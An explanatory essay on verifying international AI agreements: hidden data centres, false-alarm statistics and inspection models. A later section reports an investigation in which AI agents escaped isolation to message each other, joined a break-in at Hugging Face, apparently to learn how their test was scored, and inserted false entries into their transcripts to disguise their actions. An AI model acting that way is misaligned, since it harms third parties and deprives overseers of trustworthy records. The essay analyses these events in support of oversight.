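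*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access can often substitute for verification technology until that technology matures. At the extreme, a state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because the state would lose all its revenue from running AI for customers.

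Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site equivalent to 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one researcher's test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

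Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state actively hiding its chips had secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they caution that intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers can. A site with 10,000 H100s could repeat the V3 training run in about twelve days. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers could develop new algorithms at a secret site, though monitors could stop anyone from using those algorithms in the largest known data centres.

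### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose 5 per cent of developers break an agreement. An inspection catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that comply. The table shows the expected results for 2,000 developers, a number chosen only to avoid fractions.

| Evidence required | Violators caught, out of 100 | Compliant developers accused, out of 1,900 | Share of accusations that are correct |
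|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| Two independent alarms | 81 | 5 | 94% |

Just under half of single alarms are real, because innocent cases far outnumber guilty ones and even a small error rate therefore produces many false alarms. The same is true of intelligence alarms about a rival's superintelligence project.

Repeated testing makes this worse. A compliant developer that faces 20 tests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so rivals that retaliate after every alarm will probably punish it wrongly. If they run a second, independent test after each alarm before retaliating, the chance of a wrongful punishment over the 20 rounds falls to about 5 per cent.

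Requiring two alarms instead of one raises the share of violators who escape in a given round from 10 to 19 per cent. But most cheating takes time, and if the results of each round are independent, a violator that continues for a second round has less than a 4 per cent chance of escaping both. A violator that has found a reliable way to fool the inspectors would have a better chance, because the same trick would work each time.

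The second test also has to be free of the error that misled the first. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged developers fail again because both tests rely on the same reading of an ambiguous rule. Only 63 per cent of the developers that fail both tests would then be correctly flagged. An interview or a visit is therefore a better follow-up to a strange power reading than checking the same meter again.

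Two governments can also draw different conclusions from the same alarm if they began with different opinions of the developers. After a single alarm, a government that expected 5 per cent of developers to cheat should put the chance of a violation at 49 per cent, while one that expected 20 per cent to cheat should put it at 82 per cent. Giving both governments the same evidence would not settle their disagreement.

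How fast to retaliate depends on how much harm a delay would do. After one alarm, the odds that the rival has cheated are about even, so immediate retaliation makes sense only if giving a real cheat more time would do more harm than punishing an innocent rival. If a follow-up inspection takes a week and the suspect model needs another six months of training, waiting does very little harm. If the model could be in use tomorrow, the verifier could ask for the work to stop while it investigates.

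Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses to unclear findings that would give the parties time to find out more.

1. Ask the other side to explain.
2. Inspect the suspect site or project more closely.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.
4. In extreme cases, demand that some or all of the data centres shut down during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose it only some of the time, so that nobody can build up a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

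None of these steps requires Birch to skip its own safety tests. Like the forgiving strategies for noisy games, they allow cooperation to resume if Alder is innocent. A temporary shutdown is also far easier to reverse than a rushed release.

### Why might an honest rival refuse an inspection?

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such agreements are uncommon because inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating can also give the inspecting side a military advantage that it would want to use. Fear of cheating alone does not explain why they are rare, since a state could in principle demand inspections everywhere.

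A simplified version of their model shows how these two requirements can conflict. Suppose Birch could spend 1 on a forbidden project with a 20 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth 30 more to Birch than getting caught. Birch also receives benefits worth 10 from the agreement, which it would lose if the project succeeded or if inspectors detected it. Cheating brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5. If *q* is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, inspections deter Birch when

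10 × (0.2 + 0.8*q*) ≥ 5

so *q* must be at least 37.5 per cent. If success were worth 50, *q* would have to be at least 87.5 per cent. Now suppose that any inspection with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would also teach Alder enough about Birch's defences to make an attack tempting. They could reach an agreement in the first case but not in the second, although both would be better off with one.

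Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections never raise false alarms. They note that a high rate of false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, since a state that complied might be punished anyway.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This obstruction looked like proof of hidden weapons. American analysts knew how well Iraq had hidden earlier programmes, so they were not surprised to find little direct evidence and concluded that the work was continuing. Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

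Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while protecting secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors could visit any missile site at any time, then decided that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two governments later agreed on narrower inspections for the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting military power.

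AI data centres pose a similar problem. They hold valuable models, algorithms and customers' private data, and a list of their locations would help a government plan the kind of sabotage that some strategists expect. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to limit the civilian ones. Civilian and military data centres look much alike from outside, so inspectors would have to go in to tell them apart, which could expose the models, algorithms and data inside.

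A neutral intermediary could see everything and report only whether a party has complied, but both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies. The United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq, so Saddam's fear had some basis. A computer program might be easier to trust than a commission if both sides could examine its code, and Baker and colleagues suggest tests that output only yes or no.

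Another option is to increase openness in steps. An automated test could come first. If the result was unclear, the inspected company's own staff could examine the records. The other side's inspectors would read the company's code only as a last resort. Each step would put more secrets at risk, so the parties would take it only to resolve a specific doubt. They would also have to consider whether the results would reveal how capable a model was, since revealing this can speed up a close race.

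Better verification tools may not be enough. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to work out how to enforce one. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that arms control has been possible in tense times as well as calm ones. Negotiators who already had a tested inspection method would be better placed to act if a deal became politically possible for a short time.

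### What OpenAI showed METR

The Hugging Face break-in led to one of the most detailed outside investigations of an AI company so far. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's premises for six days in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test would be scored.

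OpenAI gave METR access to its records in stages. On the first visit, a two-day one, METR received transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. METR then took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to match each one to the transcript in which an agent had written it. From this it estimated that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Like accounting for computing power, this method compares two records that should agree.

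The records were not entirely reliable, because at least 96 transcripts contained false entries that agents had inserted while learning to disguise their actions. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A company could therefore hand over its logs in good faith without knowing its own AI had altered them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already found that companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

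METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts, because there was far too much material for three people. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR caught the model making mistakes and said it could not rule out that the model had lied.

OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates, agreed on seven questions with METR, and could remove any non-public information from the report except a basic account of the terms. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

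OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims. A commenter on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted OpenAI to grant investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have, or the law to require it after serious incidents.

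A competitor reading METR's report could be fairly confident about what the agents did in one week of July. It would learn much less about whether OpenAI had been careless, because the agreed questions did not cover the company's safeguards, its plans to fix them or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The competitor would have only OpenAI's word for the explanation that it had underestimated the model.

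### Can employees speak freely to investigators?

Investigators depend on staff to tell them which records exist and what they mean. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and praised their openness. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. They add that the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

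Suppose 100 employees know that their company is breaking an agreement, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 63 per cent. If only five people know, the overall chance is less than 10 per cent, even if each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting.

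On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more detail about the violations.

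Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told he was fired for the way he communicated with them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

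Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason that it could not explain without revealing more confidential information, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety.

The dismissals could make outside investigations less reliable even if OpenAI acted properly. Employees who do not know exactly what got their colleagues fired may tell the next investigator less than the rules allow. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, but that list does not include private evaluators such as METR. A company and its investigators could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing beforehand on what staff may disclose, as OpenAI and METR did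 on which questions to investigate.
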